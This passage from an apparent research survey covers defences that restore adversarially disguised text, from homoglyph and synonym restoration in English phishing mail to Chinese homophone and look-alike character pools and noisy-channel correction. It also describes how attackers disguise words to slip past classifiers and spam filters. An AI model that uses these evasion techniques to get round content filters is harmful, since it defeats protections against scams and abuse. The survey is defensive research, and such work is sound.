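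The comparison covers five methods. The first looks up each character in SimChar, a table of characters with similar pixels. The second uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into characters. The third is a spelling checker based on edit distance, the fourth is a BERT model that works on characters instead of words, and the fifth is GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose language model from 2024. The figures are the percentage of words that matched the original in the right position.

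| Method | Real alterations | Artificial alterations |
|---|---|---|
| SimChar table | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| OCR | 65.3 | 31.8 |
| Spelling checker | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| Character-level BERT | 99.8 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 50.3 |

The table did badly partly because it lacked many of the characters and partly because it can give only one replacement for each symbol. In the emails, the Greek letter α stood for a, o, u, d, g or q in different words, and another symbol stood for h, n or b. A three-letter word made up of that second symbol, α and an ordinary t, in that order, has 3 × 6 = 18 possible readings, including "hat", "hot", "hut", "not", "nut", "bat" and "but". The table would always produce the same one. Listing every letter that each symbol can stand for would cover all 18, but context would still be needed to choose among them.

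Character-level BERT makes that choice from the surrounding characters and sometimes chooses wrongly. It restored an altered "became" as "become" and an altered "brute" as "broke". Lee and colleagues found that it failed more often when several altered characters were adjacent.

GPT-4o mini's score may understate its ability to restore text. The model refused to process about 13% of the texts because of their content, and whenever it added or dropped a word, the words after it no longer matched the original by position. It came second on both sets on a measure that ignores word order. GPT-4o mini is also a poor guide to what current models can do.

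The near-perfect score on real emails probably overstates how well character-level BERT would restore text from a new scam. When trained on only 1% of the real sentences (about 266), the model still restored 97.0% of words, compared with only 53.2% when trained on 1% of the artificial set (about 2,990 sentences). The real emails contained 317 different altered characters, while the artificial set contained 525. Scammers also tend to reuse their texts, so a random split may well put nearly identical sentences in the training and test sets.

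### Reading the shape first, then the context

The same group combined two of these methods in *OCR-Assisted Masked BERT for Homoglyph Restoration towards Multiple Phishing Text Downstream Tasks* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2025). They drew each unusual character in a standard font, had an OCR program read the picture, and stored the results in a table of 13,488 conversions. The table gives a first guess at each letter, and a character-level BERT then corrects the guesses from context. This correction is necessary because the OCR program makes some strange mistakes, such as reading "ß" as K and "ð" as A.

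The combined system restored 95.16% of words in real phishing sentences without training on any altered text. After training on examples with known answers, it reached 99.59%. The first figure is more useful for estimating performance on new attacks, although the training text included unaltered emails from the same website, which exposed the model to the vocabulary of these scams.

Removing the OCR step lowered accuracy by about 14%. The model in that test had presumably not been trained on altered text, since the BitAbuse model had reached 99.8% on real emails without OCR. General training on ordinary text made little difference once altered examples were available. A version without it scored 99.74%, slightly more than the full system. OCR and general training therefore seem to matter mainly when a defence has no examples of the attack.

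The model outputs exactly one character for each input character, so unlike an edit-distance pool, it can't turn "cl" back into "d" or restore a missing letter.

### Thesauruses and neighbouring embeddings

To undo a synonym substitution, a defence has to find candidates by meaning. WordNet groups words into sets that share a sense. "Impertinent" and "smart" share the sense of "cheeky". The attack described earlier used this link to replace one with the other, and FGWS, the frequency-based defence, used it to restore the original.

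These pools are small. Mozes and colleagues matched the number of embedding neighbours to the average number of WordNet synonyms, which gave roughly 12 to 16 candidates per word. FGWS raised the classifier's accuracy on attacked IMDb reviews from 41.0% to 75.4%, but the attack also took its substitutes from WordNet, so the original word was likely to be in the pool. A WordNet pool leaves out most names and any synonym its editors didn't list.

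Embedding neighbours fill some of these gaps, because any word that occurs often enough in a large body of text gets an embedding. But ordinary embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "good" and "bad" can be close neighbours, and confusing them could reverse the verdict of a film review. "Counter-fitted" embeddings reduce the problem by moving synonyms together and opposites apart.

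Attackers often use the same embeddings. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) describes choosing substitutes from a word's nearest neighbours, such as "wondrous" for "wonderful", as common practice. A defence can therefore look for "wonderful" among the nearest neighbours of "wondrous", though this doesn't always work.

### Why the original may be missing from its substitute's pool

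The distance between two words is the same in both directions, but their places in each other's lists may not be. Suppose, for illustration, that five words lie along a line at these positions:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| wonderful | 0 |
| wondrous | 3 |
| miraculous | 4 |
| magical | 4.5 |
| enchanted | 5 |

The three nearest neighbours of "wonderful" are "wondrous", "miraculous" and "magical", so an attacker who chooses from the three nearest neighbours can replace it with "wondrous". But the three nearest neighbours of "wondrous" are "miraculous", "magical" and "enchanted", at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2. "Wonderful" is fourth, at distance 3, so a defence with the same embeddings and list length cannot restore it, however well it chooses among its three candidates.

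A substitute's list of nearest neighbours can omit the original word if the substitute has closer neighbours than the original does. One remedy is to include every word within a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of words. With a distance limit of 3, "wonderful" and "wondrous" are in each other's pools. However, pools become very large in crowded regions of the embedding space and empty in sparse ones. A defence can also reverse the neighbour lists in advance, so that the pool for "wondrous" contains every word that has it among its three nearest neighbours. This guarantees that the pool contains the original if the attacker used the same embeddings and list length, though a word that appears in many lists will have a large pool.

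Two words in the same WordNet set are synonyms of each other, but programs that use these sets can still introduce asymmetry. In the film review from the first section, the attack got from "engaging" to "charter" through "engage". Looking up "charter" leads back to "engage", but reaches "engaging" only if the program also adds other forms of the verb. If the attacker used a different thesaurus, the defence's thesaurus may not connect the two words at all.

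### Words that fit the sentence

A defence can hide the altered word and take a masked language model's top predictions, perhaps the first 10 or 50, as candidates. The list is the same whichever substitute the attacker chose, so the problem with "wondrous" doesn't arise. The list can help even when the substitute is random, such as "aggrandize".

BERT may rank the original word far down its list of candidates, because writers often choose words that are hard to predict, such as names, numbers or unusual adjectives. It also predicts only one token per mask, so a single mask can't produce a word that its vocabulary splits into pieces.

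Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, combined context with spelling and avoided a fixed cut-off. Their pool is BERT's whole vocabulary, with each entry weighted by its edit distance from the suspect word. They adjusted the distances to suit particular kinds of change:

- Replacing a character with one that looks similar costs less than other replacements.
- Adding a vowel costs 0.3 instead of 1 if the suspect word has no vowels, as in "drvng" for "driving".
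- Deleting a symbol that occurs repeatedly in a word costs less, since an attacker may have inserted the same symbol several times.
- Any rearrangement of the same letters has a distance of 1, so "ginvdir" is as close to "driving" as a word with one typing error.

The method also matches parts of words, so it can split "isdriving" into "is" and "driving". BERT then adjusts the candidates' weights according to the context, one position at a time. Because the neighbouring words may be wrong too, Keller and colleagues gave BERT a weighted mixture of the candidates at each of the other positions rather than a single word.

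Keller and colleagues tested the system on ten kinds of change, including look-alike characters, spelling by sound and missing spaces. They report that it performed about as well as paid volunteers who had seen three examples, while an ordinary spelling checker and Pruthi and colleagues' network did poorly. Because the pool contains the whole vocabulary, very few original words are missing, but the result depends heavily on the weights. The weights contain no information about meaning, so a synonym such as "charter" would still look like a correctly spelt word.

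### TextShelter: three repairs in a row

No single source of candidates covers every kind of change, so a defence can use several in turn. *TextShelter* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three steps, each meant for a different kind of change.

The first step reverses homoglyphs. TextShelter checks the code of every character and flags any that is not a basic Latin letter, a digit or common punctuation, so it flags the é in "café" but not a "1" in place of an "l". It then looks up each flagged character in a table, which the researchers built by shrinking pictures of characters to 3 × 3 pixels and comparing their shades of grey.

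The second step corrects spelling with an extended version of the word-recognition network by Pruthi and colleagues. The extended version adds embeddings that reflect the context, and its training data include errors in the first and last letters. Chang and colleagues tried vocabularies of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 words and found that results levelled off at around 20,000. They warn that a larger vocabulary can lead the network to wrongly change a word into a rare one.

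The last step translates the text into Chinese and back into English. Translation programs tend to produce common words and phrasing, so this often removes an odd synonym. It comes last because misspellings would cause translation errors. Order also mattered in a related test, in which Chang and colleagues combined the original word-recognition network with DISP on IMDb reviews containing several kinds of change. Accuracy was 44.6% with spelling corrected first and 26.8% with DISP run first. TextShelter reached 72.0% on the same test.

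Chang and colleagues wrongly call TextShelter the first defence designed specifically against homoglyph attacks. Woodbridge and colleagues published their detector in 2018, and Keller and colleagues included look-alike characters in a restoration system in 2021. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) presented a defence based on the appearance of characters and described an earlier one by Eger and colleagues from 2019. In their conclusion, Chang and colleagues claim more narrowly that TextShelter is the first method for texts that mix homoglyphs, misspellings and word replacements. This is more plausible, since DISP's tests didn't include homoglyphs and BERT-Defense doesn't handle synonyms.

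The main results cover three older types of neural classifier, three collections of text and three kinds of attack (character changes, synonyms and both together). TextShelter raised accuracy in all 27 combinations, by an average of 37.5 percentage points. The gains ranged from 9.9 points to 70.7 points, the largest being from 5.9% to 76.6% for one classifier on IMDb reviews with synonym substitutions. The abstract gives the maximum as 60%, but the introduction agrees with the table. TextShelter beat adversarial training, DISP and the original word-recognition network in all but one combination.

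Chang and colleagues also tested the steps separately on SST-2 sentences with both kinds of change, using one of the classifiers.

| Steps applied | Accuracy on attacked sentences (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.7 |
| Homoglyphs only | 40.1 |
| Spelling only | 49.9 |
| Back-translation only | 59.4 |
| Spelling and back-translation | 73.4 |
| All three | 75.2 |

On unattacked sentences, the full system lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 81.7%. Under attack, the homoglyph step added only 0.4 points by itself and 1.9 points on top of the other two steps. The gains were small partly because the attack chose at random between look-alikes and three kinds of misspelling, and also replaced words with synonyms, so few sentences can have contained only look-alikes. The test is therefore a poor measure of how accurately the step restores look-alike characters.

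Back-translation contributed most, but it has no candidate pool and may rephrase words that the attacker did not change. The accuracy figures measure only whether the label was recovered.

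## Candidate pools for Chinese characters

Edit distance is a good first guide to an English misspelling but almost useless for a single Chinese character, because replacing it with any other character counts as one edit. According to *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021), Chinese has more than 50,000 characters, of which about 3,500 are in common use. Even a pool limited to common characters would hold about 3,500 candidates for each suspect character.

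Pronunciation narrows the pool of candidate characters. Most people type Chinese with an input method, a program that turns pinyin into characters. Typing "jiao" brings up a list of characters with that pronunciation, and the writer picks one. A wrong choice is still a real character with the right sound, so a dictionary of characters cannot flag it the way an English dictionary flags "graffe". *RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of pinyin syllables at about 400, so each syllable has nearly nine common characters on average.

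Another difference from English is that Chinese has no spaces between words, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Chinese Spelling Correction*. In 我很蕉绿 ("I am very anxious"), nothing marks the last two characters as one word, and a program that divides the sentence with a dictionary will probably treat them as two words, "banana" and "green". A restoration system therefore has to try groups of neighbouring characters as well as single ones. A 40-character comment contains 39 pairs and 38 groups of three.

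### A sound-based pool for 蕉绿

The program first converts 蕉绿 to pinyin, jiao1 lü4, and lists the characters for each syllable. Hanbook, an online Chinese dictionary, has 51 characters for *jiao* in any tone on its page *The Pinyin jiao* and 27 for *lü* on *The Pinyin lü*. The program then combines every character on the first list with every character on the second and keeps the combinations that the dictionary lists as words.

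| Pool | Characters for *jiao* | Characters for *lü* | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tone, whole list | 51 | 27 | 1,377 |
| Any tone, first 29 *jiao* characters | 29 | 27 | 783 |
| Same tone, first 29 *jiao* characters | 11 | 10 | 110 |

The first 29 *jiao* characters include nearly all the common ones. Matching the tones removes 86% of the combinations that use them, leaving 110. The dictionary check removes almost all of these, including non-words such as 交律. It keeps 焦虑 ("extremely anxious"), the only everyday word among the 110, because Hanbook has an entry for it.

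A program doesn't have to build all these combinations, because it can index the dictionary by pinyin in advance and look up "jiao lü" directly. However, ordinary keyboards have no ü, so some sources write it as "v". p8nda's *绿*, a learners' dictionary entry, gives "lv" as the spelling to type, and MSU Libraries' *lǜ by Female Voice 1*, a recording in a university sound database, has the label "lv4" and covers 绿, 律 and 虑. A program that treats "lü" and "lv" as different syllables won't find 焦虑.

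The counts also depend on the dictionary. MDBG, which uses the free word list CC-CEDICT, shows more than 70 different characters in its first 100 results for *jiao*, and there are more after that. Many are rare or old variants that few writers would use by accident, but an attacker might choose them for that reason.

Matching tones works for 蕉绿 because both characters have the right tone. It fails for 鸭梨 (ya1 li2), the pun on 压力 (ya1 li4), because a pool for li2 doesn't contain 力. A defence can look up the exact tones first and ignore them only if it finds no suitable word. The dictionary check can also exclude the correct word, since it rejects names and new slang that the dictionary doesn't list.

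### Several readings and regional accents

Many characters have more than one reading. Hanbook notes that 绿 is usually lǜ but becomes lù in a few words, such as 鸭绿江, the Yalu River. Mandarin Temple, another learners' site, gives 蕉 a second reading, qiáo, for one literary word. A program that assigns one reading to each character can therefore miss the original. Hanbook's *jiao* list gives 教 as jiào, but it is often read jiāo when it means "to teach", so a pool that matches tones would leave it out of the candidates for a character read jiāo. Including every reading avoids this but produces more candidates. As a compromise, Su and colleagues used only the two most common readings when they generated disguised text for training.

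Regional accents add more candidates. Some speakers pronounce zh like z, or n like l, and write puns that rely on these pronunciations. Li and colleagues linked two characters if their pinyin was identical or differed only by one extra letter. This rule covers zh and z, sh and s, and endings such as -ang and -an, but not n and l, because turning one into the other means replacing a letter. It also links 焦 (*jiao*) to 家 (jia1, "home"), although the two don't sound much alike. A table of sounds that people confuse would be more accurate than counting letters.

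Pinyin represents only Mandarin pronunciation, but a pun may depend on another Chinese language. In Cantonese, 焦 and 蕉 are both ziu1, but 虑 is leoi6 and 绿 is luk6, so 蕉绿 works as a pun on 焦虑 in Mandarin but not in Cantonese. A defence that has only Mandarin readings may fail to detect a Cantonese pun.

### Characters that look alike

For shape-based pools, a program can compare pictures of characters. Li and colleagues drew each one as a 24 × 24 image and trained a neural network on 10,000 hand-labelled triplets, each containing a character x, a similar one x⁺ and a dissimilar one x⁻. If h(x) is the list of numbers the network computes for x, training minimises the sum over all triplets of

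max(0, ‖h(x) − h(x⁺)‖² − ‖h(x) − h(x⁻)‖² + α)

A triplet adds nothing to this sum once the squared distance from x to the dissimilar character exceeds the squared distance from x to the similar one by a margin α. The candidate pool for a character is then its ten nearest neighbours.

Comparing whole pictures can miss pairs of characters that share a large part. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *RoChBert* that this network treated 微 and 徵 as similar, since both have a left, middle and right part, but not 微 and 薇. The character 薇 is 微 with the "grass" component on top, which pushes everything else down. The researchers also compared stroke codes, in which each digit stands for one kind of pen stroke, and measured the longest run of digits shared by two codes. All 13 strokes of 微 appear in a row among the 16 strokes of 薇.

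Liu and colleagues point out that stroke codes have gaps too, because the same strokes can form different characters. 土 ("earth"), 士 ("scholar") and 工 ("work") are all written with a horizontal stroke, a vertical and another horizontal. Some systems therefore also record how the parts fit together. For example, Wiktionary's *綠* describes the traditional form of 绿 as 糹 on the left and 彔 on the right.

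Components often indicate pronunciation as well. Wiktionary splits 蕉 into "grass" for the meaning and 焦 for the sound. Only eight of Hanbook's 51 *jiao* characters contain 焦, including 焦 and 蕉 themselves, so requiring both a shared sound and a shared component makes the pool much smaller. But 绿 and 虑 have no component in common, so a pool based on components would include 焦 for 蕉 and nothing useful for 绿.

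The phonetic component of a character doesn't always match its pronunciation exactly. ChinesePod's *phonetic map* groups characters built on 交 (jiao), including 饺 (jiao, "dumpling"), 校 (xiao, "school") and 咬 (yao, "to bite"). A shape pool for 校 can therefore contain original characters that a strict sound pool would miss.

Attackers may also split a character into its parts. Su and colleagues give the example of 科比, the Chinese name of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, split into 禾斗匕匕. They took such splits from a dictionary of 17,803 entries. A defence can use the same dictionary in reverse, joining 禾 and 斗 into 科, but some adjacent characters are meant to be separate. For example, 女子 is an ordinary word for "woman", and joining its two characters gives 好 ("good"). A defence should therefore keep the original text as a candidate alongside the joined form instead of joining characters automatically.

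### Pinyin in place of characters

Writers can also replace a character with its pinyin. The Hugging Face download page for the language model *RoCBert* has a test sentence based on 巴黎是法国的首都 ("Paris is the capital of France"), with "ba" in place of 巴, 系 (xi4) in place of 是 (shi4, "is"), and 法 left blank for the model to fill in. The pool for "ba" is every character with that pronunciation, and the neighbouring 黎 makes 巴 easy to pick out. 系 is also the simplified form of the Cantonese word for "is", so 是 can be recovered through that meaning as well as through a Mandarin sound table.

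A defence must first divide longer stretches of pinyin into syllables. "Xian" could be one syllable, as in 先 ("first"), or two, as in 西安, the city of Xi'an. Attackers may also disguise the letters. Su and colleagues turn 科比 into "kebi" and then into "keb1", so the defence has to change the digit back into a letter before looking up the syllables.

Abbreviated pinyin, which keeps only the first letter of each syllable, gives much less information about the original word. The letters "jl" could stand for 焦虑 ("anxiety"), but also for 经理 ("manager"), 距离 ("distance"), 记录 ("record") or 简历 ("CV"). Standard pinyin has 14 syllables that begin with j and about 25 that begin with l. That makes about 350 possible pairs, each with its own pool of characters, compared with one pair for the full pinyin "jiaolü". Trying every combination of characters is impractical at this scale, so a usable pool would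 be a list of known words and popular abbreviations.

### Confusion sets from spelling correction

Researchers in Chinese spelling correction had already compiled lists of similar characters, known as confusion sets. *An Error-Guided Correction Model for Chinese Spelling Error Correction* (2023) gives the examples of 派 and 拍, which sound similar, and 门 and 们, which look similar. It also describes an earlier model that used the confusion set as its candidate pool and could choose replacements only from that set.

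There are several ways to build a candidate pool. *A Frustratingly Easy Plug-and-Play Detection-and-Reasoning Module for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) builds sound sets by comparing characters' pinyin and shape sets by comparing their strokes, and adds the sets published with SIGHAN13, a 2013 spelling competition. Its model first classifies an error as one of sound or shape, then searches the matching set. If the two characters are similar in both ways, the error counts as a sound error.

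Confusion sets are small compared with the pools above. *DISC* (2024) describes one with about 5,000 characters and 19,000 pairs, which gives an average of fewer than eight candidates per character even if each pair counts for both of its members. It's also hard to decide which pairs to include.

*Read, Listen, and See* (2021) found that confusion sets lacked 16% of the pairs of wrong and right characters in SIGHAN15, a test collection of learners' mistakes. One missing pair was 流 (liu2) and 旅 (lü3), which sound similar. Another was 跟 (gen1) and 很 (hen3), which have the same vowel and final consonant and the same right-hand part.

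The study's own model, ReaLiSe, computes sound and shape features instead of using a fixed list. It corrected 85.8% of the pairs inside the sets and 73.5% of those outside, or about 84% overall. If it could choose only from the sets, with the same accuracy inside them, it would correct about 72% of all pairs. Even if it always chose correctly, it would correct only 84%, because the remaining pairs are outside the sets. An older model, SpellGCN, used the sets to learn which characters are similar but could also choose characters outside them. It corrected 82.5% of the pairs inside the sets and 64.6% of those outside.

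*SpellGCN* (2020) shows how similarity and context work together. In one example, a learner wrote 麻坊 for 麻烦 ("trouble"). The most likely correction from context alone was 麻木 ("numb"), but 坊 (fang) sounds much more like 烦 (fan) than like 木 (mu). *Contextual Similarity is More Valuable than Character Similarity* (2022) argues that spelling correction should put more weight on context than these lists do. That may be right for a learner's essay with one mistake, but an attacker can also corrupt the surrounding text.

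### Accidents and disguises

*A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) cites a count of Chinese spelling errors in which 83% involved similar sounds, 48% similar shapes and 35% both, so 96% involved at least one of the two and only 13% involved shape alone. The small share involving shape alone helps explain why, as Liu and colleagues report, more and more spelling models leave shape out.

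A defence against disguised text shouldn't copy that decision, because an attacker can switch to characters that look similar once a filter handles those that sound similar. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study* also found that spelling models are sensitive to the mix of errors in the test, which suggests that a model trained on accidental errors may do badly when the mix changes.

Adversarial disguises also change a larger share of the characters than ordinary spelling errors do. SIGHAN15, a spelling-correction dataset, has 0.95 errors per sentence and an average sentence length of 31 characters, so about 3% of its characters are wrong. Su and colleagues altered about 15% of the characters in their training examples, the highest rate at which their human annotators could read the text without trouble. A disguise can also replace every character in a word, as when 焦虑 ("anxiety")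 is written 蕉绿.

Spelling correction normally assumes that the repair doesn't change the number of characters in a sentence. Replacing a character with a homophone keeps the number the same, but writing 禾斗 for 科 or "kebi" for 科比 changes it. A disguise can also be more than one step from the original. Li and colleagues mention that spammers write 崴 for 微, two characters that are linked in their graph only through other characters. Adding every neighbour's neighbours would catch such cases but make the pool much larger. If each character had 20 neighbours, two steps could lead to as many as 400 characters.

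### Giving the relations to the model

A defence can also use similarities between characters without replacing anything. The classifier receives the text as written, together with information about which characters sound or look alike, and learns to treat 蕉绿 much like 焦虑. This avoids wrong replacements and the need to choose a single candidate. The substituted characters stay in the text, so the tests below measure classification rather than restoration.

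AdvGraph, the system by Li and colleagues, uses the sound and shape links described above. It builds a network of 3,000 common characters, links each to the ten most similar in shape, and gives each a list of numbers that reflects its position in the network. Characters with similar neighbours get similar numbers even without a direct link, so the system can connect 崴 to 微. The classifier processes these numbers and the usual embeddings separately, then combines the results to choose a label.

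Li and colleagues collected 1,000 disguised spam advertisements and 1,000 disguised negative film comments that people had posted. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one of their two classifiers, TextCNN, an older type of neural network.

| Texts | No defence | Spelling corrector | AdvGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised advertisements | 63.0 | 75.8 | 91.6 |
| Disguised film comments | 66.9 | 73.4 | 85.7 |
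| Standard test for spam | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Standard test for film comments | 87.4 | 86.4 | 87.2 |

They also tested an adaptive attacker, who could query the classifier and its defence together and change up to four words per text. Without a defence, 70–77% of these attacks on TextCNN succeeded. The spelling corrector reduced this only to 67–76%, because the attacker could find changes that the corrector got wrong. AdvGraph reduced it much further, to 42–43%, but an attacker with a few tries would still often get through.

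RoCBert, by Su and colleagues, learns the relations during the model's general training, before it is adapted to any particular task. A program makes altered copies of sentences, using homophones, look-alikes, split characters, pinyin, synonyms and other changes. It can apply several changes to the same character, one after another. Training then brings each sentence s and its altered copy s̃ closer together by minimising

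−log [exp(sim(s, s̃)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(s, sⱼ)/τ)]

Here sim is the similarity between the model's representations of two sentences, and the sum runs over the sentences sⱼ in the same training batch. The parameter τ, set to 0.01, controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from the rest. The model also receives each character's pinyin and a 32 × 32 picture of it.

On hotel and product reviews, RoCBert was 81.6% accurate under its developers' own attack, compared with 60.1% for the next best model, ChineseBERT, which also uses the sound and shape of characters. Under Argot, an attack designed for Chinese, the figures were 68.4% and 47.8%. RoCBert's advantage was much smaller on news headlines, at 52.2% against 50.3% under Argot. It was also small on real abusive messages and spam, most of them disguised, where RoCBert reached 87.1% and the best competitor 85.9%. All the models in that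 test had been trained on disguised examples.

Su and colleagues removed the sound and shape features separately in a smaller training run. Under the Argot attack, accuracy on news headlines fell from 44.6% to 42.1% without sound and to 41.9% without shape, so the two features helped by similar amounts. Running a spelling checker before a competing model did little to improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

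General training of this kind takes a lot of data and computing power. Su and colleagues used two terabytes of text and 64 graphics processors. RoChBert is a separate system, despite its similar name, and adds the relations later, when an existing BERT model learns a particular task. It extends AdvGraph to 7,707 characters and 109,706 links, of which 32,894 mark similar sounds and 81,108 mark similar shapes. These two counts add up to 4,296 more than the total, presumably because that many pairs are similar in both ways.

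That is only about 4% of the links, whereas 35% of accidental errors involved both sound and shape. The comparison is rough because the definitions of similarity differ, but it suggests that people are especially likely to confuse characters that are similar in both ways. A candidate pool for accidental errors should therefore rank such pairs higher. Each character in the graph also has fewer than nine sound neighbours on average. With 7,707 characters and about 400 syllables, the graph must leave out many pairs that share a syllable but differ in tone.

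RoChBert combines the graph with extra training on altered texts, including the intermediate versions that an attack produces before it succeeds. On the hotel and product reviews, TextBugger, the attack Li and colleagues had used, was first limited to changing at most a fifth of the characters. It succeeded on 69.3% of texts against standard BERT, 71.3% against BERT with a spelling corrector, and 34.9% against RoChBert. With no limit on changes, it succeeded on 97.5% of texts against BERT and 64.5% against RoChBert.

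The graph alone accounts for a modest part of such gains. In a test on film comments, it cut TextBugger's success rate within the limit from 60.2% to 50.3%, while the full system cut it to 29.2%. RoChBert also did less well against unfamiliar attacks. When PWWS could make unlimited changes, about 81% of its attacks succeeded against both plain BERT and the news classifier trained on TextBugger. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 71.6% to between 67.3% and 70.3%, depending on the attack used in training, although Zhang and colleagues report no loss on such text.

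### Candidates as extra input

CVGI comes closer to restoration because it looks up explicit candidates. Xiong, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration*, illustrate it with 您有筷递超时未取, a notice about an overdue parcel in which 筷 ("chopstick") replaces 快 in 快递 ("express delivery"). All three steps leave the original sentence in place:

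1. A masked language model scores how well each character fits, and the lowest-scoring ones become suspects.
2. A graph supplies possible originals for each suspect, such as 快 and 块 for 筷. Its links cover homophones, look-alikes and characters replaced by full pinyin.
3. The system adds these candidates to the end of the sentence, with markers that show the type of link. It lets each candidate interact only with its own suspect, so wrong candidates do less damage to the rest.

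The classifier can then use several candidates at once. But it won't receive the right candidate if the first step misses 筷 or the graph has no link to 快. The graph doesn't include links based on abbreviated pinyin.

Xiong and colleagues tested CVGI with three language models on news headlines and on pairs of questions that may mean the same thing. On average across the six combinations, it raised F1 by about 1.0 point both under an attack that used the same graph and under Argot. Extra training to spot altered characters, identify the type of link and predict the right character increased the gains to 2.7 and 2.5 points, respectively. The full method, called CHANGE, needed about 13 gigabytes of text and eight graphics processors.

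The first attack is an easy case, since the graph used to make the changes also contains every original. The similar gain under Argot is therefore more informative. On real text messages, where most of the harmful ones were disguised, CVGI raised F1 for a standard Chinese BERT from 82.8% to 84.1%, and CHANGE raised it to 85.9%. RoCBert alone also scored 85.9%, and CHANGE raised it to 87.6%.

### From fixed lists to degrees of similarity

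Later work has moved away from lists that either include or exclude a character. *DISC* adds a similarity score to a spelling model's choice of output, so an unlikely pair scores lower but is not ruled out. Liu and colleagues describe a similar 2024 method that combines a large language model's judgement of the sentence with a measure of how much each character differs from its replacement in sound and shape. The homophone graph in *Breaking the Cloak!* still either links two characters or does not, but its list of target words keeps the number of candidates manageable.

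*GUIDE* (2026), a system for correcting search queries, builds the pool into the model's input. It gives all characters with the same toneless pinyin the same number, so 蕉绿 and 焦虑 become identical before the model processes them. The attacker's choice among homophones therefore makes no difference, although a substitute whose pinyin has l in place of n still would. A second version groups characters by how similar they look, with an adjustable threshold.

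This makes some unaltered text ambiguous. 权利 ("rights") and 权力 ("power") are both pronounced quan2 li4, so a model that receives only the numbers they share has to infer from context which one the writer typed. A restoration system would therefore need to keep the original characters as well.

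## Choosing a replacement from the pool

Once a defence has a candidate pool, it can score each candidate by how well it fits the sentence and how likely a writer is to have changed it into the form found in the text.

### The noisy-channel rule

The standard way to combine the two comes from communication theory. It treats the text as a correct message that has passed through a noisy channel, which changed some of the words. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and IBM applied this idea to spelling at about the same time, in 1990 and 1991. If x is the observed form, the rule is to choose the candidate c with the highest value of

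P(c | context) × P(x | c)

The first factor comes from a language model. The second, the channel model, is the probability that someone who meant c would write x. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, if the kind of change doesn't depend on the context:

P(c | x, context) = P(c | context) × P(x | c) / P(x | context)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one wins.

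Jurafsky and Martin apply the rule to the six candidates for "acress". They take the channel probabilities from counts of past errors. For "actress", the probability is the number of times typists left out a t after a c, divided by the number of times "ct" occurred. They first ignore context and use each word's frequency in a collection of 404 million words.

| Candidate c | P(c) | P("acress" given c) | Product × 10⁹ |
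|---|---|---|---|
| across | 0.000299 | 0.0000093 | 2.8 |
| actress | 0.0000231 | 0.000117 | 2.7 |
| acres | 0.0000318 | 0.0000663 | 2.1 |
| access | 0.0000916 | 0.000000209 | 0.019 |
| caress | 0.0000017 | 0.00000164 | 0.0028 |
| cress | 0.000000544 | 0.00000144 | 0.00078 |

(The figure for "acres" adds two ways of typing an extra s.) "Across" is about 13 times as common as "actress", but typists are about 13 times as likely to drop the t from "actress" as to type e for o in "across". The two effects almost cancel, leaving "across" with a slightly higher score.

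"Across" is the wrong correction, because the writer was describing a "versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" had defined her. "Across" and "actress" are equally likely after "versatile", but "whose" is about 170 times as likely after "actress" as after "across". Combined with the channel model's odds of 13 to 1 for "actress", this favors "actress" by about 2,100 to 1.

Counts of typing errors are of little use for estimating how likely deliberate changes are. For a synonym attack, a defence might treat every word in the pool as an equally likely source. "Hire", "rent", "engage" and "engaging" would then have the same channel probability for "charter", and the defence would have to choose between them by context. For example, only "engaging" fits in "a warm, laughable, ___ film".

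### When to keep the word as written

The observed word also has to be a candidate, since it may be what the writer meant. Its channel probability, α, is the chance that a writer puts down the intended word unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin set α to 0.95 for the phrase "two of thew", in which "thew" is either a slip for "the" or a rare word for muscular strength:

the: 0.476 × 0.000007 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁶

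thew: 0.0000000995 × 0.95 ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁸

"The" is about 35 times as likely as "thew", but this ratio depends on how common errors are. If the probability of each typing error fell in proportion to the overall error rate, "thew" would become more likely once writers mistyped fewer than about one word in 670. The frequency of attacks matters in the same way. A defence tuned on a test set full of altered texts will over-correct ordinary mail, where alterations are far rarer.

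A more cautious system replaces x with c only if c wins by a sufficient margin:

log P(c | x) − log P(x | x) > θ

Here P(x | x) is the probability that the writer meant the word as written. The natural logarithm of a 35-to-1 lead is about 3.6, so a threshold θ of 4 would leave "thew" unchanged. Some systems also never change certain items, such as numbers and single letters.

Another adjustment is to multiply the language model's log probability by a number λ, chosen on separate texts, to give the model more or less weight. In the "acress" table, reducing λ from 1 to 0.9 would put "actress" ahead of "across" without any context.

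### Simple-CSC: a language model and a few error rates

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction*, applied the noisy-channel rule to Chinese. (This is a different Zhou from the one behind DISP.) Their system, Simple-CSC, scores a possible correction y of the written sentence x as

log P(y) + Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | yᵢ)

The first term comes from a large language model, which rates only how natural y is as Chinese, without receiving the written sentence or any instructions. The second term compares the two sentences character by character and keeps y close to x. Simple-CSC builds y from left to right, keeping the eight best partial sentences at each step.

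The channel model, which the paper calls a distortion model, has only a few values. The researchers counted how often each relation between written and correct characters occurred in a small set of sentences with artificial errors. The last column below shows how many times more likely in context the new character must be than the written one to replace it.

| Written and correct character | Share of characters | Required advantage |
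|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.962 | – |
| Same pinyin, ignoring tone | 0.023 | 42 |
| Similar pinyin | 0.008 | 120 |
| Similar shape | 0.004 | 240 |
| Unrelated | 0.003 | about 3 million |

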